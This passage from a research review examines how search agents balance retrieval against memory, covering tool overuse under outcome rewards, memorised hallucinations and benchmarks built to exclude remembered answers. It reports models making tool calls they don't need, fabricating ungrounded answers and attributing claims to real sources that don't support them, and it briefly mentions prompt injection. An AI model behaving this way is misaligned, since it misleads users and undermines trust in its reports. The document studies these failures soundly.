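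SOAR's information block contains the model's recalled facts as well as the documents. If SOAR answers "Paris" from its recalled facts, the judge can find Paris in the block and call the answer grounded. The judge should call the same answer fabricated if Search-R1 gives it from memory, because Search-R1's block contains only documents. Part of the fall from 16% to 4% may therefore come from including recalled facts in the block. Including them helps readers tell the sources apart, but the fall doesn't show that the agent relied on documents four times as reliably.

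People checked 200 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 197. They used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement doesn't answer this question. Because most responses in such a sample are grounded, a judge could also miss several fabrications and still agree with people nearly every time.

SOAR's 3B version averaged 41.4% accuracy across seven question sets, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1 and 38.2% for IKEA. Its lead over IKEA came from questions that need several facts, such as those in 2WikiMultihopQA, where SOAR scored 41.9% and IKEA 34.2%. The two were almost level on questions that need only one fact. SOAR also searched more as training went on, settling at about 1.6 searches per question. In the example with the two films, it identified a missing date and searched again.

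Huang, Tang and colleagues then replaced the correct documents with misleading ones for 5% of the training questions, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. Training on this data raised Search-R1's fabrication rate by 2.2 points and SOAR's by 0.3. The 7B version of SOAR lost 1.9 points of accuracy, compared with 3.9 for Search-R1.

The paper treats any increase in distrust of documents as damage, which makes sense when 95% of the training documents are sound. But the experiment doesn't test whether the trained agent would reject a false document. If an agent repeated a wrong date from a tool, the paper would count it as perfectly grounded, while Varlamov and colleagues would count that response as a failure if the model had known the right date.

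### Calling tools for what the model already knows

*SMART* (Qian et al., 2025) proposed a more self-aware agent as a remedy for the opposite fault, tool overuse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You et al., 2026) looked for the causes of overuse. It used only mathematical questions and a single tool, a Python interpreter, so the tool calls it studied were calculations rather than searches.

They gave 16 models 1,319 school arithmetic problems, eight times each without the tool. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of these attempts, and complex otherwise. Then they repeated the test with the tool available. The table shows averages.

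| Models | Simple: accuracy without / with tool | Simple: calls per problem | Complex: accuracy without / with tool | Complex: calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six used through an online service | 93.2% / 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% / 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% / 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% / 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8% / 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% / 15.6% | 0.93 |

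The models called the tool almost as often for problems they could already solve as for those they couldn't, and their accuracy on the simple problems fell. Some of that fall is a statistical effect. The researchers sorted the problems using the same attempts that supply the no-tool accuracy figures, so problems on which a model had been lucky were more likely to count as simple, and a fresh run would probably have scored a little lower even without the tool. This effect can't explain the number of calls.

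### How models misjudge what they know

Zeng and colleagues then measured several models' knowledge more precisely. They had each model answer each problem 1,024 times without the tool and calculated the share of right answers. A model with a good sense of its own ability should call the tool less often on problems where this share is higher.

The number of tool calls hardly depended on how often the model could solve a problem without help. Qwen3 8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help, although having the tool lowered its accuracy once that success rate was above about 80%. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time without help, where the tool might have helped, it often made no call at all.

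The paper calls this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge where their knowledge ends. This is plausible, but a tool call doesn't prove that the model was in doubt. A model trained on thousands of examples with tool calls might make one out of habit, however sure it was of the answer.

The researchers tried to correct the mismatch with direct preference optimization (DPO). They chose pairs from 1,024 attempts at each training problem, with the preferred attempt making few or no tool calls and the rejected one making many. This reduced tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3 points in ReTool-32B, which called tools frequently because of earlier reinforcement learning. In Qwen3 8B, which had not had that training, tool use fell by only 22.7% and accuracy rose by about 1 point.

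The reduction was also smaller on harder problems. ReTool-32B went from 2.5 calls to 0.5 on school arithmetic, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is a good sign, because harder problems are where a model most needs help.

### Charging for tool calls

Outcome rewards made the overuse worse. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward for right answers alone, its calls per competition problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They explain this with a simple inequality. Calling a tool is worthwhile if

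$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{memory}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

where *R* is the reward for a right answer, Δ*C* is the extra cost of the call and λ is how much the training cares about cost. An outcome reward sets λ to zero. Even a call that raises the chance of a right answer by a hundredth of a percentage point is then worth making.

This explains why a model would make calls that are nearly useless, but not why it makes calls that lower its accuracy. The left side is negative for those calls, so even a pure outcome reward should discourage them. An explanation of them must also assume that the model misjudges its own ability or the tool's, or carries over a habit from other problems.

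Zeng and colleagues' balanced reward subtracts 0.05 from a right answer's score for each call. A right answer with the maximum of 16 calls still scores 0.2, compared with −1 for a wrong answer. Compared with the outcome reward, the balanced reward cut the 7B model's calls per problem by 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7, and the 32B model's by 60.7%, from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy stayed within about one point.

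The abstract describes the removed calls as unnecessary, but the figures include every call, even those on hard problems, and a few of the removed calls may have been useful. The 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, although with only 30 problems, the drop is little more than one problem.

Penalizing every call, whether or not the answer is right, would be riskier. If a wrong attempt scored 0 with no calls and −0.1 with two, training would teach a stuck agent to give up without searching. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in Metis, an agent from Alibaba that works with images and can run code or search. The training method computes one advantage for accuracy, using all attempts, and another for efficiency, using only the right ones. A right answer earns an efficiency reward of 1 with no tool calls, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with two. Efficiency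 has no effect until at least two attempts in a group are right, so the agent tends to learn to solve a problem before it learns to solve it with fewer calls.

Yan and colleagues argue that a single combined reward can't achieve this. A small penalty on tool calls has little effect because training divides the reward by a standard deviation that mostly reflects whether answers are right or wrong, and a large penalty suppresses calls the agent needs. But Zeng and colleagues cut calls by more than 60% with a small penalty in a single reward, so the argument seems too strong, at least for mathematics.

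Metis's tool use fell to 2%, compared with 98% after standard GRPO training, and it became more accurate. The tests covered images, documents and mathematics, where the necessary information is usually in the prompt. A rate of 2% would be alarmingly low for an agent asked about today's asking prices. The weight that training gives to economy in tool use also matters, since raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five tests used for this comparison.

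*SAAS* (2026) adapts its search penalty to the question. It trains with search both on and off, and sorts questions by whether they need a search. It penalizes every search on questions that don't need one. On questions that do, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer in the same group. It applies no penalty to unclear questions or to answers that aren't fully correct.

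### Too many calls and too little use of them

Huang, Tang and colleagues blame outcome rewards for agents that rely too much on memory, while Zeng and colleagues blame them for agents that rely too much on tools. Both claims can be true, because Zeng and colleagues count tool calls the model didn't need, and Huang, Tang and colleagues count answers that don't depend on what the agent retrieved.

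An agent can make unnecessary tool calls and still answer from memory, even on a single question. It might open the record of a house three times and then give a year that it remembers from an article about another building. An outcome reward doesn't directly discourage either fault, because it doesn't penalize the extra calls and it gives full credit for the remembered year whenever that year happens to be right.

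The remedies can conflict, however. In the perfume example, Search-R1 had already found that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, when it made a third search to find out where McComb is. Jin, Zeng and colleagues describe this as self-verification. By Zeng and colleagues' definition it would be overuse, because the call added no information. A penalty for each call would discourage it, but would also discourage the second search that SOAR made to find the missing film date.

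Whether a search is needed depends on whether the agent already has the fact, in its context or reliably in memory. A reward that counts calls can't detect this, and neither can one that only compares the answer with a source. SAAS comes closest by testing whether a question needs a search, but its reward doesn't check whether the agent used what it found. SOAR reports how often its agent searched, but not how many of those searches were unnecessary.

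The tools also differ. A Python interpreter seldom gives a wrong result for a correct program, and the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't change. A model that can solve such a problem 95% of the time loses little by skipping the tool. But a penalty on searches would encourage a model to keep giving outdated answers from memory, such as the name of a former mayor. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to search engines.

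### Memorised hallucinations

Reinforcement learning can also change what the model remembers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) points out that an outcome reward applies to the whole attempt, including any false statements made before a right answer. In its example, a model asked about a mountain considers that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, rejects the idea and correctly answers "Mount Everest". Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

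They tested six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, without a search engine, on two kinds of question. TriviaQA covers general knowledge that the models had probably met before. QuALITY asks about particular articles and stories, which the researchers first added to the models' training text. For each set, they trained on 3,609 questions for one pass using GRPO and tracked false statements as follows:

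1. They took right answers from training and had GPT-4.1-mini pick out a false statement from the reasoning, checking it against the original story or web sources.
2. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question in which one option was the model's own false claim.
3. They put this question to saved copies of the model from before and after the training step that had rewarded the claim.
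4. They did the same with false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set, which had earned no reward.

After the reward, the models chose their own false claims 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for the unrewarded claims. The effect appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions, and it largely persisted through a second pass of training. A common safeguard that penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point reduced the effect by only half a point.

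A rise of five points is small for a single claim, but between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim, depending on the model and the questions.

On TriviaQA, the models memorised false claims that they had retracted about as strongly as those they had let stand, with a gap of less than 0.2 points for every model. When a model only has to recall a fact, giving a wrong answer and then retracting it mainly gives the model practice in stating something false, whereas in mathematics, trying a wrong path and backing out of it can help the model find the right one.

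Hard questions had the largest effect, which the advantage formula may explain. A correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58 when three of four attempts are correct, but 1.73 when it is the only correct one, so training reinforces everything in it about three times as strongly. Hard questions are also the ones on which the model knows least and may have been lucky.

The researchers then replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. After training that rewarded a false claim, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often. Qwen3 14B's rate on QuALITY, for example, fell from 21.7% to 14.4%. Choosing it is a narrow form of abstention, since the model only has to reject a list of options, but the drop is undesirable in an agent that should admit when it can't find a fact.

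Choosing a false claim from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal do not treat their scores as rates of hallucination in ordinary use. But they found that the models also became more likely to generate the same false claims when answering the original questions, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to multiple choice.

The same thing could happen to a search agent, though nobody in this study trained one. Search-R1 is not trained on the passages it retrieves, but it is trained on everything it writes between searches. By SOAR's measure, 7.6% of Search-R1's right answers relied on evidence it had not retrieved. Some of that evidence was true, like the signing in Paris. Where it was false, the outcome reward would still have reinforced it, and the model might later recall it as fact or base its next search query on it.

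## Benchmarks that separate searching from remembering

Most benchmarks for search agents, like outcome rewards, give an agent full credit whether it looked the answer up or remembered it. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about which team Kobe Bryant started his NBA career with. A model can answer "Los Angeles Lakers" whether or not it retrieves his biography. Even an agent that searches first may have known the answer already and searched only to confirm it. According to *LiveNewsBench* (2026), this difficulty in telling search from memory makes it hard to measure real improvements in search.

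Researchers can take away the tools and count how many questions the model still gets right. They can also leave the search tool in place but remove every document that supports the answer. A third method is to ask about facts the model can't have learned, because they are private, very recent or invented.

### ToolQA

Zhuang and colleagues started from data that ChatGPT was unlikely to have memorised, including records of individual flights, Airbnb listings and the diaries of invented people. They built the questions in four steps:

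1. ChatGPT proposed about 50 question templates for each source of data. One asks whether the flight between two airports on a given date ran as planned.
2. People removed templates that ChatGPT could answer more than half the time without tools, such as the distance between two airports. They also removed templates that the data could not answer, which left 117.
3. Software filled the blanks with values from the data, such as a real route and date.
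4. A program ran the right sequence of lookups and calculations to produce the answer.

This gave 1,530 questions. The 800 easy ones mostly need a single piece of information, while the 730 hard ones require combining several. Without tools, ChatGPT answered about 5% of the easy questions and 2% of the hard ones. The best agent with tools answered 43% of the easy questions and 8% of the hard ones, so nearly all of its success on the easy questions must have come from the tools.

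However, this screening applies to one model at one time. Some of the benchmark's questions are school mathematics problems that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that newer models may have memorised many of the answers.

### BrowseComp without the browser

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has become a standard test of search agents. *FALCA* (2026) describes the benchmark's 1,266 questions as having short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A typical question gives several vague clues about an institution or person, and an agent may have to eliminate candidates that fit only some of them. Scores have risen quickly, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a score of 91.2% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

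*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models without any tools to examine how much of such a score comes from searching. Each model had four attempts at every question, and a question counted as answered if at least one attempt was right, a measure called pass@4. The models scored between 20.4% and 44.5% on BrowseComp, and one model reached 62.0% on its Chinese counterpart.

The highest BrowseComp score, 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5, is consistent with an average accuracy per attempt anywhere from about 11%, if the model solved each of those questions only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it solved them every time. Scores for agents with search are usually averages over single attempts, so dividing 44.5% by such a score would exaggerate the share that comes from memory. The closed-book prompt also told the models to make an educated guess when uncertain, so some of the right answers may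 have been lucky.

A right answer without tools doesn't show how the model came to know it, either. The researchers emphasise broad knowledge, which can let a model work out an answer even if the question never appeared in its training data. But *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. MiniMax M2.5 is also the smallest open model in the study, with 230 billion parameters, and larger models would normally know more. Leaked answers, or training on very similar questions, may explain part of its score.

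Smaller models remember far less. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) asked several models 200 BrowseComp questions without search. GPT-5-mini answered 2% correctly and GPT-5-nano answered none. They conclude that models can't answer the questions without documents, which is true of the models they tested but not of the larger ones in *LiveBrowseComp*. Researchers therefore have to repeat a closed-book check for every new model.

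### Removing the evidence

BrowseComp-Plus controls what agents can find by pairing 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), each question has an average of 6.1 documents marked as evidence, of which 2.9 contain enough to derive the answer. The collection also includes "hard negatives", which are documents that look relevant but don't help.

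In the blocked condition, the researchers removed all the evidence from the search index. The agents could search as usual but found only irrelevant documents and hard negatives. The table shows pass@4 for each model without tools and with blocked search.

| Model | No tools | Blocked search |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
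| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with blocked search than with no search at all.

The researchers then looked at how agents searched when the evidence was available. They traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared, either in the model's own reasoning or in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries came from its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. They also checked whether agents used supporting evidence after a search returned it, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The four models with reported results used the evidence between 25% and 32% of the time.

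These figures suggest that agents often follow their own ideas more than the leads they find, but both measures can also reflect good searching. People who search well also think of candidates and check them, and a candidate that first appears in the model's reasoning may be an inference from the documents it has just read. An agent may ignore a document because an earlier one gave it the same clue.

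### Dependence on memory, or deference to search?

The researchers call this pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". They think an agent takes a hypothesis from memory and searches mainly to confirm it, so it gets lost when it finds no confirmation. The origin of the queries is consistent with this explanation.

The blocked condition complicates this. Agents that trusted their memory over their tools would have fallen back on memory when the search failed, and their scores would have stayed close to their closed-book scores. Instead, they lost most of their right answers once they were reading misleading documents. Agents that deferred to search results would show the same loss. Varlamov and colleagues found that smaller models did defer in this way, usually giving up a right answer when a tool returned a wrong one. Agents may therefore use memory to decide what to look for but base their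 final answers on the search results.

The instructions may also have contributed. Models were instructed to give a best guess in the closed-book setting, whereas most were instructed to research rigorously and avoid unsupported speculation when searching. An agent that followed the search instructions and declined to answer when it found no support would have scored nothing. Pass@4 may widen the gap further, because four different closed-book guesses give a model four chances of being right, while four searches that end at the same misleading document give it only one.

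Another experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the search results and the instructions independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for questions that a model reliably answers correctly without tools.

| Condition | Agents need confirmation | Misleading documents persuade them | The prompt discourages guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches return nothing | Score falls | Score holds | Score falls |
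| Only irrelevant documents | Score falls | Score mostly holds | Score falls |
| Only misleading documents | Score falls | Score falls, with wrong answers taken from the documents | Score falls, mostly through abstention |
| Misleading documents, with permission to guess from memory | Score still falls | Score still falls | Score recovers |

Using only questions the model reliably answers from memory would exclude most lucky guesses. Researchers would also need to record whether the remembered answer came up during the search, because an agent that rejected the right answer has a different problem from one that never considered it.

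Rousseau and colleagues have already run part of this experiment by replacing the search engine with a language model that writes one document for each query. This let them separately control whether the document was relevant, its facts were right and its source looked trustworthy. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia.

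Relevant but false documents misled some agents more than irrelevant ones did. DR-Tulu, an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer in 34% of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59% when every document was false. With irrelevant documents, the GPT-5 models mostly abstained or kept searching until they ran out of tool calls. If the agents in the blocked condition did the same, much of their drop came from failing to answer rather than from relying on false information.

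The HotpotQA results are better evidence about whether agents keep to what they remember. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini answered 66% of the questions correctly without search and still answered 60% correctly when every document was false. It seems to have kept most of its right answers, which is evidence against a general rule that agents defer to documents. But the false documents contained severe errors, some of them easy to recognise with prior knowledge. A single plausible name from a database would be harder to reject. The same models can't be used for this comparison on BrowseComp-Plus, because they remember almost none of its answers. The comparison would need larger models like those in the blocked condition.

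### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a new set of 335 questions that a model should not be able to answer from memory. Professional annotators started from recent entries in six public databases, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Filters removed famous events, which models can quickly learn in later training, and facts that were still likely to change. Each question takes several steps to answer and has at least one clue that depends on a fact from the previous 90 days.

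In one example, the solver has to identify an art film about diaspora whose director also plays the lead. One of its two production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Other people then looked for flaws in each question and discarded it if a second answer fitted all the clues, if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones.

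Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The table shows scores for six of them, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
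| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped write them. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each set. The agents' lead over people was therefore at least 21 percentage points on BrowseComp, but at most 12 on recent facts.

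This comparison suggests that memory is the most likely reason for much of the fall. Agents also solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. This cluster largely disappeared with the new questions. But leaked answers could have the same effect, since an agent that finds a BrowseComp answer posted online can answer without memory or much searching. The agents also used a single search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than older ones.

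The change in rankings is weaker evidence. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but overtook five of them on recent facts. The researchers interpret such changes as a sign that some models had relied more on memory than others. However, DeepSeek V3.2's BrowseComp score is identical to the developer's figure reported by Wang and colleagues, so it may come from a different setup. The rank correlation is 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions and 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, a small difference with only 11 models.

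Memory still helps with the new questions, because an agent that knows the field will search better than one that doesn't. One question, for example, asks for the year of an older software vulnerability, and only the clue that leads there is recent. *BlindToChange* (2026) says these questions "largely defeat" agents that do well on BrowseComp. That seems too strong, since the best agent solved more of them than people did.

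### Keeping memory out of a benchmark

Later models will have trained on facts that are less than 90 days old today. Wang and colleagues plan for this in EvoBrowseComp, which has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. Once a year, they intend to give the questions to the best available models without tools, drop any question that most of them can answer, and have software agents write replacements from newer web pages.

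The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions it answered 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without, so it still scored above zero without tools even on facts from the current year. People given up to two hours per question solved 22% overall. Some of the automatically written questions were flawed. When people checked 400 of them, 87.8% had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence.

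A benchmark that removes memory still measures more than search skill, because a model may also score low when it runs out of tool calls. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 calls per question. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded that limit on 75.5% of English questions and answered 16.5% correctly. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit half as often and answered 34.5% correctly.

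Older question sets are still widely used, partly because they are cheap and allow comparison with earlier work. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) used five of them to study a system in which a main agent breaks a question into smaller ones, sub-agents search for the answers, and a separate model writes the final answer from their reports. If that last model could answer the question from memory, a correct final answer could hide a failed search.

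They began with 4,125 questions and removed 256 that the main agent had answered without searching. They then gave the remaining questions, without documents, to two candidate models for writing the final answer. DeepSeek matched the expected answer exactly on 36.65% of the questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%, so they chose Qwen because it answered fewer from memory.

The first filter achieved little, as the 36.65% shows, because it removed questions on which the main agent chose not to search, rather than questions the agent could answer from memory. Models often call a tool for problems they can already solve, as Zeng and colleagues found with calculation tools.

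In the same paper, single agents with search scored 37.24% using DeepSeek V4 Flash and 31.38% using Qwen3-32B. Search added nearly 13 points for Qwen but less than one for DeepSeek, assuming the DeepSeek run without documents used the same model. DeepSeek would rank higher on a leaderboard of search agents, although its whole lead could come from memory. Exact matching is strict about wording, but a score based on word overlap shows much the same pattern.

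The main agent's memory can also affect the score, even though Qwen writes the answers. Replacing the smallest main agent with DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the system's score by 11 points, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the main agent dividing the questions better. But a main agent that can guess the answer from memory can also write more useful questions, even though it is prompted not to include guesses. Testing this would require questions that none of the main agents could answer from memory.

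### Invented worlds

An invented world can rule out remembered answers without relying on recent news. Gu and colleagues built two versions of one world from facts in Wikidata, a public database. One version keeps the real names, while in the other Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Apart from the names, the documents in both versions have the same sentences and links, so the questions require the same reasoning.

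They call the difference in performance the knowledge advantage gap:

$$\text{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

Without documents, the models scored about 20 for word overlap with the right answers in the real world and close to zero in the invented one. A single round of retrieval widened this gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though both versions of the documents contain all the facts. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

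The gap came mainly from finding the documents rather than reading them. When the researchers gave the models all the necessary documents, mixed with distracting ones, the models did at least as well in the invented world as in the real one. The retriever uses a language model to index the documents, and it found fewer of the right ones when the names were unfamiliar. A language model's memory can therefore improve a search engine's results before the agent has read anything.

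In another test, an agent had to navigate from one page to another by following links. When only the link names were visible, GPT-5-mini's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher in the real world. In 48% of its steps there, its reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on a page. For instance, on the way to a page about Brussels, a model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and probably links to Belgian geography. This is a sensible use of memory, so the gap measures how much memory helps with navigation as well as with recalling answers.

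In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) keep real names but invent future events for them. For each of 1,608 questions, a language model writes a fixed set of facts that determines the answer. Another model acts as the search engine and reveals a fact only when the agent asks for that fact alone. Broad queries return irrelevant commentary. This makes the test stricter than searching the real web, where a single page may answer the whole question. Agents were good at combining the facts when they had all of them, but often failed to collect enough or misjudged when to stop.

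These worlds can't show whether an agent prefers its tools to its memory when the two conflict, because the agent has no relevant answer to remember. They can still test how it handles conflicting sources. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) puts a plausible but false article at the top of the search results in a small invented internet. The agent can't recognise the error from memory, so it has to read further and notice that other articles contradict it.

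## Released models and products with web search

Benchmarks such as LiveBrowseComp use questions that models can't answer from memory. But chatbot users ask about famous facts, obscure ones and today's news, and they want to know how many mistakes remain once the chatbot can search. The most direct test is to ask a released model the same questions with search off and then on.

### Search off and search on

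In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two models from late 2025. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment "according to authoritative guidelines". A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

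Outside programming, an automated judge checks the replies claim by claim:

1. It extracts individual claims together with the source cited for each. The researchers sampled five claims from each reply.
2. It searches the web for the source and other evidence, up to five times if the first results are not enough.
3. It downloads the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages.
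4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

For programming, the judge reads the whole reply and fails it if any package, import or function in it doesn't exist. To save money, the researchers ran each model on 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and all 200 programming questions. The table shows hallucination rates in percent.

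| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. For comparison, GPT-5.2's average without search was 11 points lower than GPT-5's, with both in thinking mode. Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where Claude and GPT-5.2 both did worst without it.

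The hallucination rate went up with search in two comparisons, GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with no obvious pattern, so a change of two points means little. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate on programming, so its benefit seems to depend on how the model uses its search tool as well as on the subject.

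A rate of 60% includes true statements with wrong citations as well as false statements, and without search the model has to remember the citation as well as the fact. Few people ask a model without search for exact references, so the test probably overstates what search adds to an ordinary conversation. The judge also makes mistakes. On roughly 120 claims about research papers, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched the human verdict 88% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

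Without search, models also repeated errors from earlier turns. In conversations about research papers, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later. By then the first reply was in the model's context, so the model was repeating from context an error that had first come from its weights.

### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because the model gets the source's details wrong, or because the source doesn't say what the model claims. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

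For research papers, Fan and colleagues report how many claims failed each check, and many failed both. Subtracting the claims with a faulty citation from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The table gives the results as percentages of claims.

| Model | Faulty citation | Real source, claim unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
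| The same with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| The same with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Search removed more than three quarters of the faulty citations in both models. But GPT-5.2 still attributed unsupported claims to real papers in nearly half of all cases, almost as often as before, partly because more of its claims now had a real source that it could misreport. Among claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

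A model can confirm that a paper exists from a page of search results, but it has to read the paper to support a detailed claim. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think likely explains the difference between them. If so, GPT-5.2 lost points because it chose more authoritative sources that it couldn't read.

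The errors that remain are also harder for a user to catch. A user can detect an invented paper by searching for its title, but if the link leads to a real paper, they have to read the paper to discover that the claim isn't in it.

### Developers' own figures

Developers publish much lower error rates in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. At least one major error appeared in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses and 7.3% of GPT-5's. The rate per response is higher because a response usually contains many claims.

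OpenAI used prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, few of which require a precise reference to a medical guideline. The gap between 0.8% and the 38.2% that Fan and colleagues measured with search therefore comes more from differences in the questions and scoring than from an error in either test. Aigazine's summary doesn't separate results with search from results without it, so these figures compare models but don't isolate the effect of search.

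Results for GPT-5 from 2025 suggest that the effect of search varies greatly with the topic. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models without browsing had hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. Search could hardly improve on that. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 in thinking mode answered 95.1% of questions correctly with search, which is close to the highest achievable score because an estimated 3% or so of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

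More recently, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection, in which text from a web page or other tool contains instructions meant to hijack the model. This makes browsing safer but doesn't help with pages that are wrong or out of date.

### How models behave when they don't know

A product depends more on search if its model guesses when it doesn't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

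Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Fully right answers don't appear in this formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is different from how often a user will see a wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

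| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 81 |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 28 |

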